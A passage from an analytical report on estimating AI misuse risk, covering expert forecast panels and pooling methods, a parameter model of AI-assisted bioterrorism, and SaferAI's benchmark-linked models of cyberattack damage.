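Here q is the probability that AI gains the ability by early 2026, and r is the risk if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks q is 5% must put r at about 0.24%. When AI then gains the ability, this forecaster should raise the estimate to 1.5%. Group medians don't have to follow this equation exactly, but a fivefold gap needs an explanation.

The wording of the questions does not explain why the new conditional estimate was lower. The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the estimate slightly higher. Differences between the panels could explain more. The new panel had a larger share of superforecasters and a separate group of virologists, and individual estimates vary so widely that two panels could easily have quite different medians. However, the median estimate of the risk without any stated condition was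 0.3% in both surveys, and the superforecasters in the first survey had given conditional estimates similar to the experts'.

Circumstances had also changed by the summer of 2025. Some developers had put safety classifiers on their models, and the first panel had thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk. Its 0.4% estimate is close to the new panel's 0.3%, but it also assumed mandatory screening of DNA orders, so it does not exactly match the situation in 2025.

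Another explanation is that the first panel treated the test as a sign of much broader progress. Forecasters who expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030 may have assumed that if it did so by 2026, it would also be advancing quickly at everything else, including guiding people through laboratory work. o3 passed the test, yet novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than those without it. The new panel did not know about the laboratory result, but it could see that the high test score had not been followed by obvious changes in what people could do. The test may have been easier for AI than the experts had assumed, and so less informative.

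The new panel's members may also not have known about the o3 result or not thought about it. Asking the original 68 people the same question again would separate some of these explanations, because a change in their answers could not come from a change of panel. Until someone does this, developers should be wary of using conditional estimates as triggers. A company that had adopted the first panel's figure would have concluded in April 2025 that the yearly risk was 1.5%, five times the new panel's estimate.

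### How pooling changes the answer

A panel's estimate also depends on how the analyst combines the individual forecasts. Suppose five people estimate that a model adds 0.005, 0.01, 0.3, 1 and 5 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack. The median is 0.3 points, the mean is 1.26, and the geometric mean (the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together) is 0.15. If the limit is 1 point, the model fails only if the company uses the mean, and if the limit is 0.2 points, it passes only if the company uses the geometric mean. If the limit is 0.01 points (one in 10,000), it fails by all three measures, even though two of the five people think it is within the limit.

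The mean, geometric mean and median respond very differently to extreme forecasts. If the highest forecast rises from 5% to 20%, the mean rises to 4.26%, the geometric mean rises only to 0.20% and the median doesn't change. If the lowest forecast becomes 100 times smaller, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.06%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

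The mean has the strongest theoretical justification when the limit is on probability or expected harm. If a decision-maker thinks each of the five people is equally likely to be right, the overall probability of an attack is the average of their probabilities. The person who says 5% accounts for 79% of that average, which is appropriate if there is a one-in-five chance that this person is right. But if the 5% came from carelessness or a habit of avoiding small numbers, most of the estimate comes from one person's error.

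The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone is estimating the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because the errors then roughly cancel on a logarithmic scale. The median is the hardest for one person to manipulate, which is useful when some panel members may have an interest in the result. However, the median would still be 0.3% if the two highest forecasts were 50% instead of 1% and 5%, and a safety limit should reflect forecasts that high.

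For a risk threshold, a company should therefore normally start with the mean and check which forecasts contribute most to it. If one person accounts for most of the total, the company can ask for the reasons behind that forecast before deciding whether to rely on it. Published summaries often make this check impossible. The quartiles that Parry and colleagues report imply that the mean of their first survey was at least 0.33%, but they set no useful upper limit. If the highest tenth of forecasters averaged 10%, for example, the mean would have been above 1%.

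### What happened after older forecasts

In 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), which collected estimates from 85 security experts. The table shows their answers for attacks in the following ten years. The nuclear question covered any attack with a nuclear explosion, while the others covered major terrorist attacks.

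| Type of attack | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that none of these attacks had happened, and judge the experts' predictive ability to be poor. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because if the risks were independent, the chance of a decade with no attacks was still 33% using the four median estimates and 20% using the means. Two decades without attacks are stronger evidence, since at the same rates their probability would be about 11% with the medians and 4% with the means. The experts probably did overestimate the risks, but the first decade disproved only the forecasts of people who had said 100%, including four on the nuclear question.

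Booker and colleagues made a similar calculation for illustration, treating the experts' answers on nuclear attacks as a prior and updating it on the lack of attacks. The mean ten-year estimate fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

The survey's internal problems are clearer than its errors about the world. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, although the risk should be higher over ten. Across all the attack questions, 12.3% of answers were between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the range below and 3.7% in the range above. Many of these respondents probably answered exactly 50%, which can mean "I don't know". For biological attacks over ten years, 11 of 79 answers were in the 50% to 59% range. If all 11 were 50%, they contributed about 7 percentage points to the mean of 32.6%.

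Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it and concluded that most had taken the results at face value. They recommend that future surveys ask for a range as well as a single number, record the experts' reasoning and publish the individual answers without names. The individual answers would let other researchers pool the forecasts differently.

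Discover's *Bioterror Attack Likely in the Next 5 Years, Congressional Report Says* covered a similar warning, a 2008 report which predicted that terrorists would probably carry out a major biological attack somewhere in the world within five years. No such attack happened in that time. A single forecast can be wrong by bad luck, but together with the Lugar survey this one suggests that specialists in this field have tended to overestimate the risk.

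In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that level in July 2025.

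Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals were no more accurate than simple formulas that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a good reason to use panels even though their members disagree.

In this tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists, so a company that gave more weight to accurate forecasters' risk estimates would not have settled the disagreement.

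In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that the median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction from pathogens by 2100 at 0.012%, while the median biorisk expert put it at 1.01%, about 84 times higher. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and the organizers had recruited some experts because of their interest in existential risk. The two groups gave fairly similar answers about particular causes, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates for each cause, or that the experts had other causes in mind.

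Forecasters have therefore made errors in both directions. They underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Correcting for only one of these errors could make the overall risk estimate less accurate.

Specialists sometimes forecast better than generalists. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Nuclear programs take years and leave evidence that a specialist can recognize, but a secret plot by a few people might not, so this advantage may not extend to forecasting catastrophic misuse.

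### Attempts to improve low-probability forecasts

Analysts can improve forecasts by correcting them for known biases. Since people avoid extreme probabilities, an analyst can push every forecast further from 50%, for example by raising its odds to the power of 1.5. This lowers a forecast of 30% fairly modestly, to 22%, but lowers a forecast of 0.3% to 0.0165%, a reduction by a factor of 18. An analyst who chose the power based on ordinary questions would have no evidence that such a large correction is right for rare events.

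Researchers can also change how they ask the question. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a response to the Forecasting Research Institute's plans for such work, suggests using comparisons and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". An expert who struggles to choose between 0.1% and 0.01% may find it easier to say whether an attack is more likely than a familiar event with a known frequency. The choice of events could bias the answer, as it may have done in the survey of college graduates, so researchers would need to try several sets.

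Even with better questions, forecasters' skill with small probabilities still needs testing, because ordinary tournaments hardly measure it. Researchers could collect 1,000 unrelated questions with known answers about rare events that do sometimes happen, such as unusual accidents or sudden bankruptcies. If a forecaster gives each event a 0.3% chance, about three should happen. If 15 happen, the forecaster's estimates are about five times too low.

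AI forecasters could make such tests much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that the best of them now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard where several frontier models estimate catastrophic risks every week. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research and gives a short rationale with its probabilities. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

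Weekly estimates would let a company see whether a forecast changes when its condition comes true, without assembling a new panel. But Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the problems that AI forecasters have yet to solve. The models' success on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that they estimate small probabilities well, for the same reason as with people. They could answer thousands of questions about rare events without getting tired, and good results would justify more trust in their estimates of small probabilities. There would still be some doubt about their forecasts of an epidemic caused by terrorists, because skill at forecasting accidents and bankruptcies might not carry over to an attack that has never happened.

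## A worked model of AI and bioterrorism risk

When a panel gives a single probability for an attack, readers can't tell which assumptions it depends on. A risk model splits the path to an attack into steps and estimates each one, so readers can check the steps and replace the numbers they disagree with. The US government built such models for bioterrorism years before language models could help attackers, and critics found a weakness in them that also affects models of AI misuse.

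### The US government's assessments

A 2004 White House directive called on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. The 2006 assessment used an event tree, which breaks an attack into a series of events and gives each possible outcome a probability. The events included terrorists' choices, such as the target and biological agent, and steps such as production, release, detection and response. DHS combined the probabilities with estimates of deaths to rank the agents by risk.

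The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this work at the department's request. Their main objection, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), was that the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. Real attackers look for the option that suits them best, and they may change their plans when defenses change.

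Suppose attackers can choose between two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, and analysts expect them to take the first route 80% of the time. The government spends its whole budget on blocking the first route and cuts its chance of success to 1%. If the probability of choosing each route stays fixed, the overall chance of success falls from 10% to 2.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%). But if the attackers notice and switch to the second route, the overall chance stays at 10%.

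Two members of the review committee, Brown and Cox, later went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that an estimate of attackers' choices can be less accurate than a random guess if the attackers use it, for example by picking whatever the analysts consider unlikely.

The National Research Council (2008), the part of the National Academies that ran the review, also reported mathematical errors in how the model treated multiple attacks. It said the model's estimates of consequences were more detailed than existing knowledge could support. The committee advised against using the framework for biological, chemical or radioactive threats and suggested alternatives such as game theory, which analyzes how each side would respond to the other.

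DHS promised that its later assessments would adopt every recommendation it considered credible and actionable, but it objected that some went far beyond a review of methods. A more basic reply is that a probability can describe an analyst's uncertainty about an attacker's choice even though the attacker doesn't choose at random. The analyst can then make a new estimate for each set of defenses, which would avoid the mistake in the example. Game theory also has a weakness, because it requires assumptions about what attackers want and know, and many real attackers plan badly.

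The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called an updated version of the DHS process a significant computational advance, but complained that it still took little account of what is known about adversaries' intentions and abilities. Intentions and abilities are also the hardest to estimate in a model of AI misuse.

### Six parameters and their evidence

Righetti published his model of AI and bioterrorism through GovAI, a nonprofit research organization. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who build a known virus and release it to cause an epidemic, without direction from a state or terrorist organization. It multiplies six numbers:

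expected deaths per year = people × laboratory success × operational success × attempt rate × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The table shows Righetti's central estimates without AI help. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | Data |
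| Share able to do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.05% | Forecasts and judgment |
| Share of these who overcome other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% | Reference classes and judgment |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Reference classes and judgment |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Private expert opinion |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Data on natural epidemics |

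A reference class is a set of similar past events whose frequency an analyst uses as a guide.

The number of people is the parameter with the best evidence. Righetti started with American statistics on degrees and wealth, reduced the count of older PhDs because their skills may be out of date, and scaled the result to the world. His 90% range for STEM graduates is 10 million to 40 million, which is narrower than the ranges for most other parameters.

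Experts disagreed much more about laboratory success. Some told Righetti that even biology PhDs would struggle outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. Righetti's estimate also depends on how long people keep trying. He assumes that of those who spend a month trying, about a third continue for three months and 8% for a year. The median forecaster in the 2025 survey by Williams and colleagues gave STEM graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. Most of the expected successes therefore come from the few people who continue for a year.

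Righetti's summary table labels operational success as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the body of his report defines it as the share who succeed, meaning they can do the laboratory work and also overcome obstacles outside it, such as getting materials and avoiding the police. The second definition fits his results. It gives about 97,500 people able to carry out the whole process, close to the 89,000 he reports, while the first gives about 230,000. The text also mentions a rate of 50%, but the 26% in the detailed table fits the results better.

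One guide to this parameter is a database of terrorists who tried to get unconventional weapons, in which ten of the 48 individuals who pursued biological agents (21%) obtained one. People who have already succeeded at difficult laboratory work are probably more capable than most of those 48, so Righetti adjusted his estimates upward.

The attempt rate counts people who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti looked at past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons, as well as mass shootings, pilot suicides and plots to kill American presidents. He settled on 0.03 attempts per million STEM graduates per year, or one in 33 million. But an appendix to his report averages two methods to get one in a billion, with a range from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion. The model's rate is therefore about 30 times the appendix's estimate and above its range.

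An arithmetic error may explain part of the gap. The appendix reports 32 plots to kill a president since the Second World War, a rate of about one plot per 400 million adults per year. The main text gives the rate as 32 plots per 400 million, which is 32 times too high, and uses it as one of its main comparisons.

Righetti estimated the chance of an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that known viruses include one able to start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounded up to 20%. Outsiders can't easily check these numbers because he based them largely on private conversations and left out some of the reasoning that could help an attacker.

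Estimates of deaths per epidemic come from studies of natural outbreaks, some covering the past four centuries. The data are good, but a deliberate epidemic might differ from a natural one. An attacker would try to avoid a mild virus but might have to settle for one that is easy to make.

### The arithmetic with and without AI

To estimate AI's effect, Righetti imagines that future models pass two tests. In the first, a three-month laboratory trial, they raise STEM graduates' success rate at making a virus by 10 percentage points. In the second, they help STEM graduates write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory.

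Righetti then raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for PhDs, and to 1% for everyone else. He also doubles the attempt rate for people without PhDs, because more people may try if they expect to succeed. He leaves operational success unchanged. AI should raise it, but people who need AI for the laboratory work are probably less capable in other ways, and he assumes the two effects cancel.

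The next table multiplies the central estimates for each group. A "capable" person could do the laboratory work and overcome the other obstacles.

| Group | Capable people without AI | Expected releases per year | Capable people with AI | Expected releases per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 19,500 | 0.0059 | 39,000 | 0.0117 |
| STEM graduates | 52,000 | 0.0016 | 572,000 | 0.0343 |
| Others | 26,000 | 0.0003 | 520,000 | 0.0104 |
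| Total | 97,500 | 0.0077 | 1,131,000 | 0.0564 |

If a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.0077 × 0.2, or 0.15%, without AI and 0.0564 × 0.2, or 1.1%, with it. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI but a fifth with AI.

Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from each parameter's range. The yearly probability of an epidemic rose from 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). The deaths would come in rare epidemics, about one a century at 1% a year, each of which could kill millions of people.

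The result that the laboratory trial would measure accounts for about a third of this increase, and Righetti's judgments about its wider effects account for the rest. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to 11% and changing nothing else takes the yearly probability from 0.15% to 0.47%. Adding the assumed gains for PhDs and everyone else brings it to 0.68%, and also doubling the attempt rate brings it to 1.1%.

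Even that third may be too large. Participants in a trial are paid to keep going, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who work for one month would continue for three. If AI raises the success rate by 10 percentage points only for those who last three months, the overall success rate of STEM graduates rises by about 3 points instead of 10. The yearly probability with AI is then about 0.7%. But AI could also encourage people to persist, or let some finish sooner.

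In another scenario, AI or other technology also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. Righetti then raises the chance of an epidemic to 30% and the deaths per epidemic to 10 million. The yearly probability goes up only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000 a year.

### Medians, means and extreme outcomes

Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,800 deaths a year, not the 2,000 that Righetti reports. His figure is lower because it is the median of the simulation's results, while 2.5 million is close to the mean of his range for deaths, which runs from 100,000 to 10 million. Over this range, a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) has a median of 1 million but a mean of about 2.7 million.

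The median of a product does not always equal the product of the medians. Suppose two independent factors can each be 1, 2 or 9 with equal probability, so each has a median of 2 and a mean of 4. The nine possible products are 1, 2, 2, 4, 9, 9, 18, 18 and 81. Their median is 9, but the product of the medians is 4. Their mean is 16, which equals the product of the means. More than half of this mean comes from the case in which both factors are 9.

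The mean is the right estimate to compare with a limit on expected harm, as it is with pooled forecasts. Righetti's simulated results are roughly log-normal, and for ranges as wide as his the mean is about four times the median. Expected deaths would then be roughly 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it. AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year, compared with a difference of 12,000 between the medians. The 5% of cases with the most deaths would account for about half of each mean.

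The result therefore depends heavily on how an analyst treats the worst epidemics. Most of the historical sources and forecasts that Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers these averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. An analyst who assumes that a lone attacker could not cause such an epidemic would cut the estimate of expected deaths by more than half, even with every other assumption unchanged.

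### The eleven reviewers

Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft of the model and entered their own estimates for each parameter. They could also give a final answer that differed from what the model calculated. They could then revise their answers, as in the Delphi method. The table shows their median answers, with the medians of their 5th and 95th percentiles in parentheses.

| Reviewers | Yearly probability without AI | Yearly probability with AI | Deaths per year without AI | Deaths per year with AI |
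|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) | 5,000 (58 to 237,000) | 7,000 (500 to 550,000) |

These medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers had read his estimates and reasoning first. The reviewers also disagreed widely, and for some parameters one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

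The experts' medians are also inconsistent with each other. The probability of an epidemic triples with AI, but deaths rise by only 40%, even though this scenario doesn't make the virus any less deadly. Each median can come from a different expert, so together they may not describe any one expert's view.

Some of the reviewers' objections would change the results considerably. Three reviewers thought it too speculative to assume that AI would make more people try, and that assumption accounts for almost half of the increase in Righetti's estimate. The median expert and the median superforecaster also thought the chance of an epidemic depended on the attacker's training. If that chance is 20% for PhDs but only 10% for everyone else, the yearly probability with AI falls from 1.1% to about 0.7%. Several reviewers had trouble with operational success, and one found it too "intertwined" with laboratory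 success to estimate separately.

### How much the result depends on intent

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Righetti's central estimates. The ranges for the attempt rate and the chance of an epidemic roughly match his 90% ranges. For laboratory success, the table uses his range of 0.1% to 4% without AI, and an uplift from AI of 5 to 15 percentage points.

| Input changed | Yearly probability without AI | Yearly probability with AI |
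|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate, from ten times lower to ten times higher in every group | 0.015% to 1.5% | 0.11% to 11% |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic, from 10% to 40% | 0.08% to 0.31% | 0.56% to 2.3% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success | 0.13% to 0.25% | 0.8% to 1.4% |

The attempt rate matters most by far, changing the probability by a factor of 100, compared with four for the chance of an epidemic and about two for laboratory success. The effect is smaller if the attempt rates of the three groups vary independently, but all three estimates are likely to be wrong in a similar way because they rest on much the same evidence.

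An uplift trial could narrow the uncertainty only in the last row. To detect a rise from 1% to 11% with 80% power, it would need about 85 people per group, or 170 in total, somewhat more than the 100 Righetti specifies. Models from mid-2025 probably raised success rates by less than 10 percentage points, since the Active Site trial's confidence interval ended at 6.9. If STEM graduates without AI succeeded 6.6% of the time, as in that trial, instead of 1%, the yearly probability without AI would roughly double to 0.33%, although the trial's tasks were simpler than the whole process.

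Even a perfect trial might not settle the decision, because the risk also depends on how often capable people attempt an attack. Suppose the trial showed an uplift of exactly 10 percentage points for STEM graduates and AI had no other effects. About 520,000 more people would then be capable of an attack. At Righetti's main attempt rate of 0.03 per million, they would raise the yearly probability of an epidemic by 0.31 percentage points, 31 times a limit of one in 10,000. At the rate of one in a billion in his appendix, they would raise it by 0.0104 points, almost exactly the limit.

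The National Academies' criticism also applies most strongly to the attempt rate. People who now plan shootings or bombings might consider a virus if AI made it seem achievable, so the rate could more than double. Publicity about AI and bioweapons could have the same effect even if AI gave little help. Ability and willingness also multiply each other's effects. Righetti found that raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10% still left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and that raising their attempt rate to one per million left them below 33,000. Making both changes raised expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

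Intelligence agencies may be able to improve the estimate, because they know about plots that never became public. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the United States seriously intend to use the poison ricin, over 30 times the rate in public records. But few of these people would want to start an epidemic.

### Scenarios the model leaves out

Righetti chose lone attackers because they are among the least likely to succeed today, so AI could raise their chances more. The model therefore leaves out states, terrorist organizations and groups of more than five people. It also omits diseases that don't spread from person to person, toxins, chemical weapons, attacks on crops, accidental releases and pathogens that someone steals or collects from nature.

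Some of these could cause as much harm as the attacks in the model. Righetti cites a 1993 US government estimate that a large anthrax attack on Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, though such an attack would probably take more resources than a lone attacker has. He suggests treating his results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI models that reach these levels of ability. That is reasonable in that the model leaves out some scenarios, but his total could still be too high if attempts are as rare as his appendix suggests.

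The AI scenarios also assume that developers and governments add no new safeguards, so the results are not estimates of residual risk.

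## Models of cyberattack risk and thresholds based on expected harm

Cybercrime is a good first test for a model of AI risk because attacks happen every day and often leave records. SaferAI developed a general method for estimating risks from AI and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Anterola and colleagues later used the same basic equation to propose a minimum threshold for all AI companies.

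### How a benchmark score becomes a damage estimate

Murray and colleagues divide the method into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
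4. Choose key risk indicators, such as benchmark scores, as evidence of how much AI could help.
5. Ask experts how each value would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of yearly damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies this method to scenarios ranging from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to state hackers who steal weapons designs. In its most detailed scenario, ransomware groups of about ten people break into small businesses, copy their files, lock the originals and demand payment.

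To estimate the number of groups, the researchers started with about 700 criminal affiliates, who carry out attacks using software from larger ransomware organizations. They assumed that 200 of these were skilled groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups attacked businesses of this size, and that 40% of those both copied and locked files. About 29% of the remaining groups would get in through a flaw in a public website or device, leaving roughly ten groups. The table shows some of their estimates for attacks without AI.

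| Quantity | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% |
| Chance of running malicious software | 50% | 20% to 90% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% |
| Chance of spreading to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 15% to 50% |

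Five other technical stages have most likely values of 80% to 90%. Multiplying the values for all nine technical stages gives a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed about 130 times, and about 40 of their victims would pay.

To link these numbers to AI's abilities, the researchers then used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which tests AI on real software flaws. They ranked the Cybench puzzles by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For BountyBench, they had an AI model rank the tasks by difficulty in several ways, then combined the rankings.

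They then asked experts to estimate the chance that attackers would succeed at a given stage if they used an AI model that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. If the experts thought such a model would raise the chance of getting in from 60% to 75% and the chance of spreading from 65% to 78%, the overall chance of success would rise by half (1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5), from 6.4% to 9.6%.

AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, which the researchers had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest of 47. They added these ranks to get 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. A model that solved only the tasks ranked 29th, 35th and 41st would get the same rating, even though it could find flaws that are harder to find than any in the 14 easiest tasks.

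Benchmarks can also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted in 2025, but Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% in 2026 and rejected the benchmark as saturated. A risk model based on Cybench can no longer distinguish well between the leading AI models.

### Human experts and AI-simulated experts

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between two rounds of estimates. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, covering ten quantities at five levels of task difficulty. This took about eight weeks and cost roughly $10,000, so the panel covered only that one of the nine scenarios.

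The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Some expected AI to bring in new criminals. Others replied that technical skill was not the main barrier, citing a ransomware organization that had required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Many also found it hard to say what success at coding tasks implied about ransom negotiations. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of task difficulty.

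For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defense. They tested this approach on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and always within 15%, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

Differences of this size compound when the model multiplies the estimates. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% below the human panel's, their product would be about 37 times smaller. In the full ransomware model, the human panel's estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

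The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because the same AI model produced all their answers. They sometimes predicted less uplift from a more capable model, although they were told that it could do everything the weaker model could. A human expert checked all their estimates for implausible values. Nobody knows whether the human panel or the simulated experts came closer to the truth, but the results for eight of the nine scenarios depend on the simulated experts' estimates.

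### What the simulations found

The researchers combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, they picked one expert at random, drew a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplied the values. Suppose one expert expects no change in the number of attackers or in attempts per attacker, while another expects both to quadruple. Taking both values from the same expert multiplies total attempts by an average of (1 + 16)/2, or 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each quantity would give an average of 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25, because some runs would pair one expert's high estimate with the other's low one.

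With the AI of late 2025, estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. The estimates rose further if AI could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single quantity explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. One reason is that the simulated experts thought more attacks would attract more police attention.

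Uncertainty generally grew with AI's abilities. In the human panel's results, the mean increase was above the interquartile range (the middle half of the simulated values), so a minority of very high estimates had a large effect on the mean. This matters for a limit on expected harm because expected harm is a mean.

Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. They calculate the mean of a quantity as

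(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 100, so its mean is 23.5. A simulated expert then predicts that AI will raise the most likely value to 12, with a range of 8 to 20. The mean falls to 12.7 even though the most likely value rose. The simulated experts often gave such narrow ranges, so some of the apparent reductions may only reflect a difference in how they expressed uncertainty.

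The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and finding the stages where defenders could do the most good.

### Many narrow questions or one broad question

Researchers disagree about whether this much detail improves the estimate. A company could instead describe a new AI model to a panel and ask how much damage the model would cause in a year.

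SaferAI's researchers prefer narrow questions because experts find them easier to reason about. Two experts who give different overall estimates may also be imagining different attacks, and a narrow question makes this less likely. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that breaking a question into parts can improve estimates, though they did not test models like these. A detailed model also shows which stages contribute most to the risk.

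Critics reply that agreement on narrow questions can hide a more important disagreement. If experts accept every input but still disagree about total damage, they must disagree about how to combine the inputs. The organizers settle that question, the hardest part of the problem, when they choose the model.

The model may miss changes in how attackers and defenders behave. Suppose AI raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 2% to 4%. If nothing else changes, damage doubles. If the higher profits attract twice as many attempts, damage quadruples. If businesses then improve their backups and reduce the chance of success to 3%, damage is three times the original.

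The easiest targets may also run out, governments may intervene, and AI may make new kinds of attack possible. Murray and colleagues hold defenses fixed because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume attackers can use all of an AI model's abilities, so their results don't estimate residual risk.

The model treats its quantities as independent, apart from their shared link to benchmark scores and experts. This assumption can change the mean considerably. Suppose two quantities are each equally likely to be 1 or 9. The mean of their product is 25 if they are independent, 41 if they are always high or low together, and 9 if one is always high when the other is low.

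In the ransomware baseline, the estimated number of attempts is linked to the assumed success rate. The researchers estimated attempts per group in three ways. They got 150 a year from staff time, 350 from the number of successful attacks per criminal, and 400 from the income a group needs to stay motivated. They settled on 200, but their second and third estimates relied on the assumption that about 10% of attempts succeed. If the true rate were 5%, the same reasoning would imply twice as many attempts and the same number of successes. Ignoring this link therefore makes the number of successful attacks look more uncertain than it is. Ignoring other links makes it look less uncertain than it is, since attacks that succeed more often attract more attackers. Statisticians could include such links, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each one is.

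Experts who answer a broad question might consider all these effects or forget some. SaferAI's researchers would like to ask both kinds of question and use the broad answers to check the detailed model. If the two estimates differed by a factor of ten, the experts could look for the effect that explains the difference.

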